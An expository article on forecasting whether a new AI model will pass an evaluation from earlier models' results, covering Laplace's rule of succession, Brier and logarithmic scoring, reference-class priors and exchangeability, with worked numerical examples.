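# Predicting a new AI model's evaluation outcome from the results of earlier models

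## What is being forecast, and what the record contains

Predicting a new AI model's evaluation outcome from the results of earlier models is a problem in statistical forecasting. An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to test AI models. The results of several models on the same evaluation form a record, and an updating rule is a formula that turns the record into a probability that the next trial succeeds. The oldest such rule comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published it in the eighteenth century for trials of any kind. Applying it takes one line of arithmetic, but deciding what counts as a trial is harder, and a mistake there makes the forecast unreliable under any rule.

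FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 exceptionally hard mathematics problems, is a good example. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, describes the conditions in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model may reason at length and run Python code, and it must submit a Python function that returns the answer. It can use up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per problem, and at 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. It earns one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. Two of the 43 problems are public, so the scores on Epoch AI's site are normally based on the other 41.

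The harness is the software that presents the items, gives the model its tools and collects its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools, always tests the model and harness together. A result therefore applies to a configuration, which is the model plus the harness, prompt, tools and reasoning effort that the testers gave it. Stanford AIMS's forecasting contest, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, counts one model under two harnesses as two subjects.

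To call a score a pass or a fail, someone has to set a pass mark, which is the lowest score that counts as passing, such as 22 items out of 43. They should set it before the new result comes in, because otherwise the forecast has no fixed target.

### Why forecast a result that a test could supply

The obvious reason to forecast an evaluation result is to save money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected the cost of one complete run for three frontier models. The cost ranged from $715 to $935 on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-repair items from real Python projects, and from $641 to $2,270 on SWE-bench Multimodal. A team pays again each time it changes the prompt, the harness or the model, and a development cycle can include dozens of such runs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one evaluation because the expected cost was about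 $20,000. Small models can cost so little to test that there is little point in forecasting their results. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents on Earth systems and natural hazards, puts the cost at about $3,270 for Claude Fable 5 and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Earlier results also help with planning the test. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used the public results of ten randomly chosen submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict, without running anything new, how much a score would fluctuate if a tester drew 40 items from only a few of the software projects. For designs with two or more projects, the prediction came within 3% of the median for the other 119 submissions.

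Some decisions depend on an evaluation result or cannot wait for one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) observe in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that evaluations inform the choice and deployment of models. A developer who gives a new model an 80% chance of reaching the threshold for a dangerous ability has reason to prepare safeguards before the test. Stanford AIMS considers hospitals, schools and businesses, which must judge whether a system suits their purpose and often have few resources for testing it.

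### Models, items and runs

A trial is one attempt that succeeds or fails, and a pass rate is the share of trials that succeed. Neither term has a definite meaning until we specify what counts as a trial, and there are three options.

If each trial is a model, the forecast is whether the next model will reach the pass mark. Each earlier model counts as one pass or one failure, and the pass rate is the share of earlier models that passed.

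If the trials are items, the question is what share of the evaluation the new model will solve. That share can mean accuracy on the particular items in the evaluation or accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates the two. Two models may differ clearly on the particular items even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference across the wider universe.

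If the trials are repeated runs, the forecaster is predicting how often the model will succeed on a given item. A model's answers vary between runs, so each item has its own success rate, as in Anthropic's example of 90% on one task and 50% on another. How a forecaster should interpret that rate depends on what the user needs. At 75% per run, a model succeeds at least once in three runs about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time.

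The same average score can come from quite different behaviour across runs. A model that scores 50% may solve half the items every time and never solve the rest, or it may solve each item on half of its attempts. NIST found a milder case in two groups of items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% on both groups. On questions about small tables of data, their results were fairly consistent from run to run but differed more between questions. On questions about the validity of logical statements, their results varied more from run to run and less between questions.

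### Chance in the test

A score is not the same thing as the rate behind it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a share of items solved, that is, the typical distance between the measured share and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of items. For a true rate of 50% on 43 items, the formula gives √(0.25/43) = 0.076, or about 7.6 percentage points. Such a model will score below 42% or above 58% in roughly one test out of three, with no change in its ability. Measured data agree fairly well with the formula. When Qiu drew 40 items at random from SWE-bench Verified, scores scattered by 7.1 points, compared with the 7.9 points the formula gives for a true rate of 50%. The measured scatter should be somewhat smaller, because many of the submissions had true rates well away from 50% and the draws came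 from a pool of only 500 items.

The formula works poorly when a model solves almost all or almost none of the items. If a model solves all of 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true rate were known for certain. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations and found that error bars of this kind are usually too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

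Miller also separates the error that comes from which items are in the evaluation from the error that comes from run-to-run chance in the answers. In his worked case, where the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of items supplies one third of the variance and run-to-run chance supplies two thirds. On 43 items, the corresponding standard errors are 4.4 and 6.2 points, which combine by adding their squares. The next model will be tested on the same 43 items as its predecessors, so only the 6.2 points apply to a forecast of its score on those items. Running each item four times and averaging the results would halve that error to 3.1 points.

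This kind of chance affects whether a model reaches any pass mark. If the mark is 22 correct out of 43 items, and the items are independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 50% passes exactly half the time. A model with a true rate of 60% passes about 91% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% passes about 9% of the time.

Two forecasters can both give a 50% chance of a pass for different reasons. The first knows that the model's true rate is 50%. The second thinks the true rate is either 40% or 60% but cannot tell which, so she averages the 9% and 91% chances of a pass that those rates give. Evidence about the model's ability would move her forecast towards 9% or 91%, but it could not improve the first forecaster's, because he is uncertain only about luck on the day. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues call this kind of luck irreducible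 uncertainty and contrast it with reducible uncertainty, which comes from limited information or limited modelling. The results of earlier models can shrink only the reducible part.

### Many items, one model

Adding test items makes each model's score more precise but does not add models to the record. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, for a total of 3,000 answers. Success rates ranged from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% for o1. That is a lot of data on each of the six models, but it provides only six observations for predicting how a seventh will do, and their wide range is the most useful information for that prediction.

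Lengthening an evaluation barely helps a forecaster who knows only that the next model is of the same sort as the earlier ones. Suppose that the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that testing each model on 43 items adds a standard error of 7.6 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 7.6²), or about 21.4 points. With a hundred times as many items, the error drops to 0.8 points, but the standard deviation of the scores drops only to 20.0.

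The same problem arises whenever data come in clusters. Miller treats questions about a shared passage of text as a cluster and notes that if the results within a cluster always agree, the cluster counts as a single observation. Qiu measured the effect with school mathematics problems built from templates. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from only ten templates. When the question is about models, each model is a cluster, and its items correspond to problems from one template.

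### Ten earlier models

Suppose ten models have taken an evaluation with a pass mark that its designers set in advance and never changed. In order of release, the first seven failed and the last three passed. What is the chance that an eleventh model, about to take the test, will pass?

The record contains A = 3 passes and B = 7 failures among n = 10 models. An updating rule gives a predictive probability, the probability that the next model will pass. The rules closest to Laplace's use only these two counts. They assume that the order of the results carries no information, an assumption known as exchangeability, so they give the same probability for seven failures followed by three passes as for the same ten results in any other order.

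The counts leave out the order of the results, which most people would find the most striking thing about the sequence. They also leave out how far each failing model fell short (by one item or by forty), who built it, which configuration the testers used, and whether a second run would have turned a narrow failure into a pass. With only ten results, though, a forecaster who tries to explain every detail will find an explanation that fits whether or not it is true. A defensible forecast lies somewhere between 30%, the overall share of passes, and near-certainty, which would follow from taking the last three results as the new normal.

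### Scoring a probability

A forecast given as a probability, such as 80%, can be scored, which is hard to do with "it will probably pass". The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better, and perfect forecasts score 0. An 80% forecast for the eleventh model scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails, while a 30% forecast scores 0.49 or 0.09. Stanford AIMS notes that a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasting 30% for each of the ten earlier models would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21, though that 30% pass rate could be known only after all ten results were in.

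Squaring may look like a technicality, but it is what makes honesty pay. Let p be the chance of a pass as the forecaster really sees it, and f the number she announces. Her expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster's expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the probability she believes and f is the one she announces. The first term comes from chance in the event, and her forecast can't change it. The second is zero when she announces exactly what she believes. If p = 0.7, a case that Zhou and colleagues also work through, announcing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Announcing 100% raises it to 0.30, and announcing 50% raises it to 0.25.

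A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a strictly proper score. A forecaster who believes a model has a 70% chance of passing would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes certainty much more heavily when it is wrong. If a forecaster gives a model a 0% chance of passing and it passes, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

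A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A 90% forecast that fails gets a poor score of 0.81, but even well-calibrated 90% forecasts fail one time in ten. Judging an updating rule therefore takes many forecasts. The caution about clusters also applies here, because a thousand forecasts about one model's items test the rule on only one model. The Stanford AIMS contest partly addresses this by scoring each system-evaluation pair separately, then averaging those scores with equal weight regardless of how many answers each pair contains.

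## Laplace's rule of succession

If A models have passed an evaluation and B have failed, out of n in all, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next model this probability of passing:

(A + 1)/(n + 2)

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the rule to a memoir that Laplace published in 1774 and credits its name to the logician John Venn, one of its critics. The rule assumes that all the models share one fixed but unknown pass rate p and that, given this rate, they pass or fail independently. It also assumes that before any results come in, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior).

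### Averaging over the unknown pass rate

Laplace explains the reasoning in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) with an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. The urn therefore holds either one white ball and one black, or two white. A mixed urn would produce two whites a quarter of the time, and an all-white urn would do so every time. If the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, their probabilities are now 1/5 and 4/5. The chance that the next draw is white is (1/5 × 1/2) + (4/5 × 1) = 9/10.

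The rule of succession works the same way for pass rates, but with infinitely many possible rates instead of two urns. The steps for the record of three passes and seven failures are as follows.

1. If the pass rate is p, the chance of getting these ten results in this order is p³(1 − p)⁷.
2. Since p is unknown, average that chance over all values from 0 to 1. The average is the integral of p³(1 − p)⁷, which equals 3!7!/11!, or 1/1320. (The exclamation mark means a product of whole numbers, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)
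3. The chance of the same ten results followed by a pass is p⁴(1 − p)⁷. Its average is 4!7!/12!, or 1/3960.
4. Divide the chance of all eleven results by the chance of the first ten. This gives 1320/3960, or 1/3.

With A and B in place of 3 and 7, dividing (A + 1)!B!/(n + 2)! by A!B!/(n + 1)! gives (A + 1)/(n + 2).

### Counting positions on a table

We can get the same answer without calculus by using a thought experiment from Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763, after Bayes's death. Balls come to rest at random on a table, and the first ball serves as a marker. Each later ball counts as a pass if it stops to the left of the marker and a failure if it stops to the right. The pass rate is therefore the share of the table to the marker's left. Since the marker is equally likely to stop anywhere, that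 share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as under the uniform prior.

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* works through a case with five later balls, two of which stop to the left of the marker:

LL|RRR

The next ball can take any of seven places in this row, and three of them are to the left of the marker, so the chance of a pass is 3/7. For the ten models, three balls on the left and seven on the right leave four places on the left and eight on the right, so the chance is 4/12. In general, A balls on the left leave A + 1 places there and B balls on the right leave B + 1, for a total of n + 2, so the chance of a pass is (A + 1)/(n + 2).

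All twelve balls rolled in the same way, so the last one is equally likely to finish in any of the twelve places. The gaps between the balls on a real table would have different widths, which would matter if we knew the balls' positions, but we know only their order.

### When only a finite number of models will ever take the test

A pass rate in Laplace's sense is the share of passes in an infinite sequence of trials, but no evaluation will ever be run on infinitely many models. Each model is also counted only once, as in Zabell's example of a birdwatcher who tags each raven after noting its colour so that she never counts the same bird twice.

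In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the rule for this situation. He considered drawing balls without replacement from an urn containing a finite number of black and white balls, and assumed that every proportion was equally likely. He found that if every ball so far has been black, the chance that the next is black is the same as under Laplace's rule, however many balls the urn held at the start. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier had already found this in 1799, and their result also covered cases where balls of both colors had been drawn.

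Laplace's rule is easy to check by hand in a small case. Suppose only three models will ever take an evaluation, and totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes are equally likely. The first model passes with probability 1/2. The first two both pass with probability (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/3. If the first has passed, the second therefore passes with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. Laplace's rule gives the same probability, (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

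Zabell explains why the two results match. A uniform prior on p makes every total number of passes among N models equally likely, which is what Broad assumed about his urn. Any given sequence of results therefore has the same probability under both set-ups. A forecaster can do without hidden pass rates as long as she thinks that all totals are equally likely and that the order of results does not matter. Bruno de Finetti's theorem later made the second condition central.

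### What the rule gives for ten models

The rule gives 4/12, or about 33%, for three passes among ten models. It gives 1/12 (about 8%) for no passes and 11/12 (about 92%) for ten. The rule in effect adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the record, which moves every forecast from the observed share towards 50%.

The rule's adjustment matters most when the plain share is close to 0% or 100%. After ten failures, a forecaster who used the plain share would forecast 0%, and her logarithmic penalty would be infinite if the eleventh model passed. With a forecast of 1/12, she would instead receive a large but finite penalty equal to the natural logarithm of 12, or about 2.5.

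We can test the rule by using it to forecast each of the ten models from the results before it. It gives the first model a 1/2 chance of passing. With each failure the forecast falls, to 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, reaching 1/9 for the eighth model, which passes. The rule gives the ninth model 2/10 and the tenth 3/11, and both pass. The Brier score over the ten forecasts is 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because the rule lost almost all of its advantage from the seven failures on the three passes. This is only one invented sequence, but any sequence with a late run of passes will hurt a rule that ignores order.

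### The chance of a first pass among several future models

Often the forecaster wants to know whether any of the next several models will pass, for instance when ten have failed and a developer plans around the first success. Suppose that n models have all failed. The next one fails with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the one after that fails with probability (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on, up to (n + m)/(n + m + 1) for the last of m models. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and the chance that all m models fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one pass is therefore

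m/(n + m + 1)

After ten failures, the chance that at least one of the next ten models passes is 10/21, or about 48%. The chance is exactly 50% over the next eleven models, and in general over the next n + 1 models after n failures.

The ten models share the same unknown pass rate, so if the first few fail, the rate is more likely to be low and the rest are less likely to pass. Treating the models as separate coin tosses, each with the next model's 1/12 chance of passing, ignores this and gives 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or about 58%, which is too high.

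### The sunrise

Laplace's most famous use of the rule is to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he puts the beginning of history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on every one. He offers odds of 1,826,214 to one, which is what the rule gives. He then adds that the number is "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can interrupt it at present.

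The sunrise example predates Laplace. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise only probable would look ridiculous. Price answered him in an appendix to Bayes's essay, imagining a person new to the world who watches the sun return each day. Price warned that his figures assumed "a previous total ignorance of nature".

Later readers mostly skipped the caveats. Zabell thinks Laplace may have received more ridicule for this calculation than for anything else he wrote. John Maynard Keynes reported that a German philosopher, Bobek, had used the rule to show that the sun had no better than a 2/3 chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. (Zabell recalculates the probability as 0.56.) The result follows from the rule's assumptions, and it is absurd because those assumptions don't fit the sun.

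One fault of the rule is that it uses only the number of passes and failures, so a forecast of an evaluation result can easily leave out other relevant knowledge. After ten failures and no passes, the rule gives the next model a 1/12 chance of passing, even if the latest model missed the pass mark by a single item. A forecaster can reasonably start from 1/12, but she then has to adjust it for other evidence, such as that near miss.

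The uniform prior is also a poor fit because it gives zero probability to any single value of p, including p = 1 ("the sun always rises"), and no number of sunrises can change that. According to Arbital, "always" and "never" deserved special weight even in Laplace's day. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving them that weight in 1919, and Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau discuss a version that Haldane published in 1932 in their paper *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. An evaluation's pass rate may also be exactly zero, for example because a bug in the scoring script rejects correct answers, and every failure should make that explanation more likely.

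### Events that have never happened

Before any trials, the rule gives success a probability of 1/2. Tom Davidson objected to this in a 2021 report on when developers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the objection with the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, which many regard as the start of AI research. If the attendees had applied Laplace's rule with one trial a year, they would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The 91% is m/(n + m + 1) with n = 0 and m = 10.

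The uniform prior also causes this problem. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this prior gives a success rate between 0 and 0.0001 the same probability as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many real processes succeed only in rare edge cases. With no earlier results, the rule predicts a 50% chance that the first model passes. That is higher than the designers of a very hard evaluation would expect, and too low for a test of routine skills.

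Davidson's reply is to choose the probability of success on the first trial, f, from reference classes, which are groups of comparable past cases. For AGI he used, among others, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and notable mathematical conjectures. After n failures the chance of success on the next trial becomes

1/(1/f + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials becomes m/(1/f + n + m − 1). With f = 1/2 these are Laplace's formulas again. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures bring the estimate down to 1/200. A more confident prior would move less, and the family of Beta priors lets the forecaster set that confidence separately.

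For an evaluation, the reference class could be earlier evaluations of similar difficulty. Suppose that on two of 40 such evaluations, the first model tested passed, so f is 5%. After ten failures, the next model's chance of passing is 1/30, or about 3%, compared with 8% under Laplace's rule. The chance of at least one pass among the next ten models is 10/39, or about 26%, compared with 48% under Laplace's rule. The choice of f can therefore matter as much as the record when the record has only ten models, though it would hardly matter after a thousand failures.

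The difficulty is choosing the reference class, which Epoch AI acknowledges makes a very large difference to the conclusions. Its own account illustrates this, apparently by accident. The text gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, which by the formula above would imply roughly a 14% chance of AGI by 2036. But the table of results, for trials of one year each, shows a 4% chance, which requires f to be about 1 in 300. I would still rather use a debatable f than 50%, which everyone knows is wrong.

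### What counts as one trial

Counting trials is harder when the record covers a stretch of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gives the next decade a 1/3 chance of an earthquake. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. With shorter and shorter trials, the answer approaches 50%. The answers differ because the choice of trial length changes the prior. Before seeing any data, Ada gives a decade without an earthquake a probability of 1/2, while Byron's yearly trials give it only 1/11.

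Their correction is to let the cuts become infinitely fine. Divide the past period T into N pieces and the future period t into pieces of the same length. By the formula for several trials, the chance of no event in the future period is (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1), and as N grows this approaches

1/(1 + t/T)

For a record with S events, Sevilla and Erdil assume that events arrive at an unknown rate. Their prior has density proportional to 1 divided by the rate, the only shape that stays the same whether we measure time in days or years. They then add one imaginary event, because otherwise a record with no events would imply that none will ever come. After a record of length T, the chance of no event in the next period of length t is (1 + t/T) raised to the power −(S + 1). If the record starts at the first event, S excludes that event.

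If every model has failed an evaluation for two years, the formula gives a 1/3 chance of a first pass in the coming year, whether developers submitted ten models in those two years or fifty. This is useful when people disagree about what counts as a separate model, but it is a drawback if developers are about to submit models twice as fast, because the estimate stays the same.

The same reasoning helps with minor variants of a model, such as different sizes or reasoning settings. Suppose that ten releases, each with five variants, have produced 50 failures. Laplace's rule gives the next variant a 1/52 chance of passing, or about 2%. A forecaster who reports this as the chance for the next release has counted past results in variants but future ones in releases. If the next release also has five variants, the chance that at least one passes is 5/56, or about 9%, which is close to the 8% she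 would get by counting releases throughout. Counting variants instead of releases therefore changes the forecast little here, provided that she uses the same unit for the past and the future.

Dividing the record unevenly into trials changes the forecast far more. Suppose that, in the record of seven failures followed by three passes, the three successful developers each submitted five variants, all of which passed, while the other seven submitted one model each. The record would then show 15 passes and 7 failures, and the forecast for the next model would rise from 33% to 67%. Sevilla and Erdil's formula doesn't fix this because it still depends on the number of successes. The simplest fix is to count each release once, because variants of one model tend to pass or fail together.

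The correction also does not answer Davidson's objection. Sevilla and Erdil say that the imaginary event in their formula makes it too aggressive in the same cases as Laplace's rule, especially when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. They consider priors built from reference classes better when the information is available, and offer their formula as a quick substitute.

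Choosing f can also deal with the cutting problem, if f is made smaller for smaller trials. If f is 5% per release and each release has five variants, a forecaster who counts by variant should use about 1%. After 50 failed variants, the chance that at least one of the next five passes is then 5/154, or 3.2%. Counting the same record as ten failed releases gives 3.3%.

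## Exchangeability, the assumption behind rules that only count

Laplace's rule and Davidson's variant of it ignore which models passed and when. A forecaster can consistently ignore this information if she judges the models exchangeable, meaning that reordering the results would not change the probability she gives to the whole sequence.

### What the definition requires

For three models, exchangeability requires pass-pass-fail, pass-fail-pass and fail-pass-pass to have the same probability. The three sequences with a single pass must also share a probability, which can differ from that of the sequences with two passes. In general, for any n trials and any r of them, the probability that those r succeed and the others fail must depend only on r and n (Lindley, 1982, *The Role of Randomization in Inference*).

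Drawing balls from an urn of unknown composition meets this condition. Suppose the urn is either one-quarter white or three-quarters white, with equal probability, and the rest of the balls are black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. White then black has probability 3/16 under either composition, and so does black then white, so the order makes no difference. Each draw has a 1/2 chance of being white, so the draws are identically distributed, but they are not independent. If the first ball is white, the urn is probably three-quarters white, and the chance that the second ball is white rises to 5/8.

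Independent trials with the same success rate are always exchangeable, but a forecaster who treats trials as independent cannot learn from them, because independence gives the next observation the same probability whatever came before (Fortini and Petrone, 2024, *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*). When balls are drawn from an urn with unknown contents, the draws have no physical effect on one another. They are dependent only in the forecaster's probabilities, because each draw is evidence about what the urn contains.

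Identical distribution, on the other hand, is too weak. Suppose half the balls in an urn are white and half are black, and a clerk writes down the color of each draw twice. Every entry in his list has a 1/2 chance of being white. But the first three entries are white, white, black with probability 1/4, and they can never be white, black, white.

### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and failures behaves like independent trials with one unknown pass rate. For any such sequence there is a prior w(p) over the pass rate p such that each particular ordering of A passes and B failures has probability

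∫₀¹ pᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ w(p) dp

This is the average from Laplace's derivation, now weighted by whatever prior the forecaster holds. In the urn example the prior puts half its weight on p = 1/4 and half on p = 3/4, so the integral becomes a sum of two terms.

The p in the formula is the share of models that pass in the long run. The theorem does not require p to have been drawn at random. Fortini and Petrone stress that the urn's composition is fixed, though unknown, and that exchangeability describes how the forecaster uses her information. The models also don't need to be equally able. If half of an endless supply of models are certain to pass and the other half certain to fail, a forecaster who cannot tell them apart can treat each as having a 50% chance of passing.

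Many priors can give the same probabilities for a short sequence, although only one fits an infinite sequence. Gnedin (2026) notes in *Exchangeable testing against an unknown benchmark* that the probabilities for n results depend only on the first n moments of the prior, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. Suppose one forecaster has a uniform prior, and another thinks the pass rate is equally likely to be about 21% or about 79%. They give the same probability to every possible set of results from the first three models. If all three pass, their forecasts for the fourth model are 80% and 78%. After ten passes, their forecasts for the next model are 92% and 79%.

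### Sequences that come to an end

The theorem requires a sequence that could continue forever. In one of Gnedin's examples, three players are ranked at random and the other two each play the middle one, so exactly one of those two wins. Each is equally likely to win, so the two results are exchangeable, but if the first player wins, the second is certain to lose. No prior over a shared pass rate can produce this, because under any such prior a success either raises the chance of the next success or leaves it unchanged. The sequence cannot be extended to even a third exchangeable trial, because every pair of results would have to differ, which is impossible with three results and only two outcomes.

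Every finite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to drawing tickets without replacement from an urn whose number of winning tickets may be unknown. Suppose an evaluation's designers promise to pass exactly three of eleven models, and a forecaster knows nothing that distinguishes the eleven, so the results are exchangeable. If three of the first ten have passed, the eleventh will certainly fail, although Laplace's rule gives it a 33% chance of passing. Exchangeability alone therefore doesn't justify Laplace's forecast.

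A fixed pass mark sets no quota for passes, and a forecaster can usually imagine evaluating any number of further models. Lindley notes that de Finetti's result is approximately true when the number of trials has an upper limit. The approximation is good when that limit is large. For example, if exactly 500 of 1,000 models would pass, the chance that the first two both pass is 24.97%, compared with 25% for independent trials.

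### Why only the counts matter

The expression pᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ is the same for every ordering of the same results. The forecast for the next model is the same ratio as in Laplace's derivation, with a general prior:

∫₀¹ pᴬ⁺¹(1 − p)ᴮ w(p) dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pᴬ(1 − p)ᴮ w(p) dp

The only inputs are A, B and the prior w(p). So two forecasters who judge an endless sequence exchangeable can disagree about the next model only if their priors differ. Setting w(p) = 1 gives Laplace's rule.

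The prior can matter a great deal even when the counts are identical. Lindley imagines that the last 20 births in a maternity unit were all boys, and that 20 tosses of a thumbtack all landed point up. He puts the chance that the next baby is a boy at a little over 0.51, because the long-run share of boys is well known. He has no such knowledge about the tack, so he thinks it is nearly certain to land point up again. Laplace's rule gives 21/22, or about 95%, in both cases. The prior has less influence as the record grows. Gnedin notes that for any prior with a positive, continuous density, the odds of a pass approach A to B when both counts are large.

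However, a rule that uses only the counts is not necessarily exchangeable. According to Fortini and Petrone, the forecasts must also make a pass followed by a failure as likely as a failure followed by a pass for the next two results. Suppose a forecaster adds five percentage points to every forecast from Laplace's rule because she expects models to improve. Before any results, she gives pass-then-fail a probability of 0.55 × 0.283, or 15.6%, and fail-then-pass a probability of 0.45 × 0.383, or 17.3%. Even this small adjustment breaks exchangeability, so de Finetti's theorem no longer provides a prior that would justify her forecasts.

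### Which models resemble the new one

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as using data about some units to make a statement about another. They complain that standard methods concentrate on the data and tend to ignore its connection with the new unit. To supply that connection, they define a new unit as exchangeable with n earlier ones if all n + 1 are exchangeable together. Ten earlier models may therefore be exchangeable among themselves but not with the eleventh.

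The statistician Ronald Fisher expressed a similar idea by asking which population an individual belongs to. Lindley and Novick find this less helpful because it doesn't explain how to recognise a member. A single unit cannot change a long-run frequency, but it can break exchangeability. For example, a forecaster who knows that a developer trained one model on the evaluation's answers cannot treat that model like the others, even though it will not affect the long-run pass rate.

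Whether a forecaster judges models exchangeable also depends on the result she is forecasting. If she knows which developers bought chemistry data, she could judge the same models exchangeable on a poetry test but not on a chemistry test.

Lindley and Novick use a medical example to show why the assumption matters. Doctors give a treatment to 40 of 80 patients, and the numbers who recover are as follows.

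| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment appears to help patients overall but to harm both men and women, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It arises because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often with or without treatment. For a new patient who is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the chance of recovery is (60% + 20%)/2 = 40% with treatment and (70% + 30%)/2 = 50% without it. The forecaster should therefore consider patients exchangeable within each combination of sex and treatment, but not across the whole treated group.

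The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Lindley and Novick replace the treatment with a white variety of plant, the untreated group with a black variety, recovery with a high yield, and sex with tall or short growth. The farmer should now use the overall figures and plant the white variety, because variety partly determines a plant's height. Christensen, discussing the same examples, adds that a choice can only draw on variables observed before it is made, and the farmer learns a plant's height only after sowing.

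The same table could come from tests of AI models. Suppose testers ran 40 models, most of them large, in a new harness and 40 in an old one. If "men" stands for large models and "women" for small ones, a large model in the new harness has a 60% chance of passing, rather than the overall 50%. But if the rows separate models that gave long answers from those that gave short ones, and the harness affects length, the forecaster should use the overall 50%. She also doesn't know before the test how long the answers will be.

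### Checkpoints, newer models and code numbers

For AI models, exchangeability means a forecaster could shuffle the names, release dates and developers among the results without changing any of her probabilities. A quick check is to pick two models and ask whether "the first passes and the second fails" is as likely as the reverse.

Two models released five years apart will usually fail this check. Few people would think the older model is as likely to pass a hard programming test that the newer one fails as the reverse. A forecaster might still judge the models exchangeable if she had no reason to expect progress on the test, for example if it measured a habit that developers had never tried to change.

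Two checkpoints of one model, meaning copies saved at different points in its training, pass the check if they were saved only an hour apart, because swapping them makes almost no difference. But adding an unrelated model can break exchangeability. Suppose each of the three has a 50% chance of passing the evaluation, the checkpoints agree 95% of the time, and the third model's result is independent of theirs. The chance that both checkpoints pass and the other model fails is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 24%. The chance that the first checkpoint and the other model pass while the second checkpoint fails is about 1%. Exchangeability would require these probabilities to be equal, because both outcomes contain two passes and one failure.

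Now suppose the forecaster knows each model only by a randomly assigned code number. She has no reason to treat model 4 differently from model 7, so all the models are exchangeable for her. This holds even if she knows that two of them are checkpoints of one model, as long as she doesn't know which two.

Learning the release dates can then destroy exchangeability without any change in the models. Suppose the forecaster knows that five of ten coded models are old, with a 10% chance of passing each, and five are new, with an 80% chance each. Before she sees any dates, she is right to give "model 4 passes and model 7 fails" and the reverse the same probability, 26%. Once she learns that model 4 is old and model 7 is new, the first probability drops to 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the second rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

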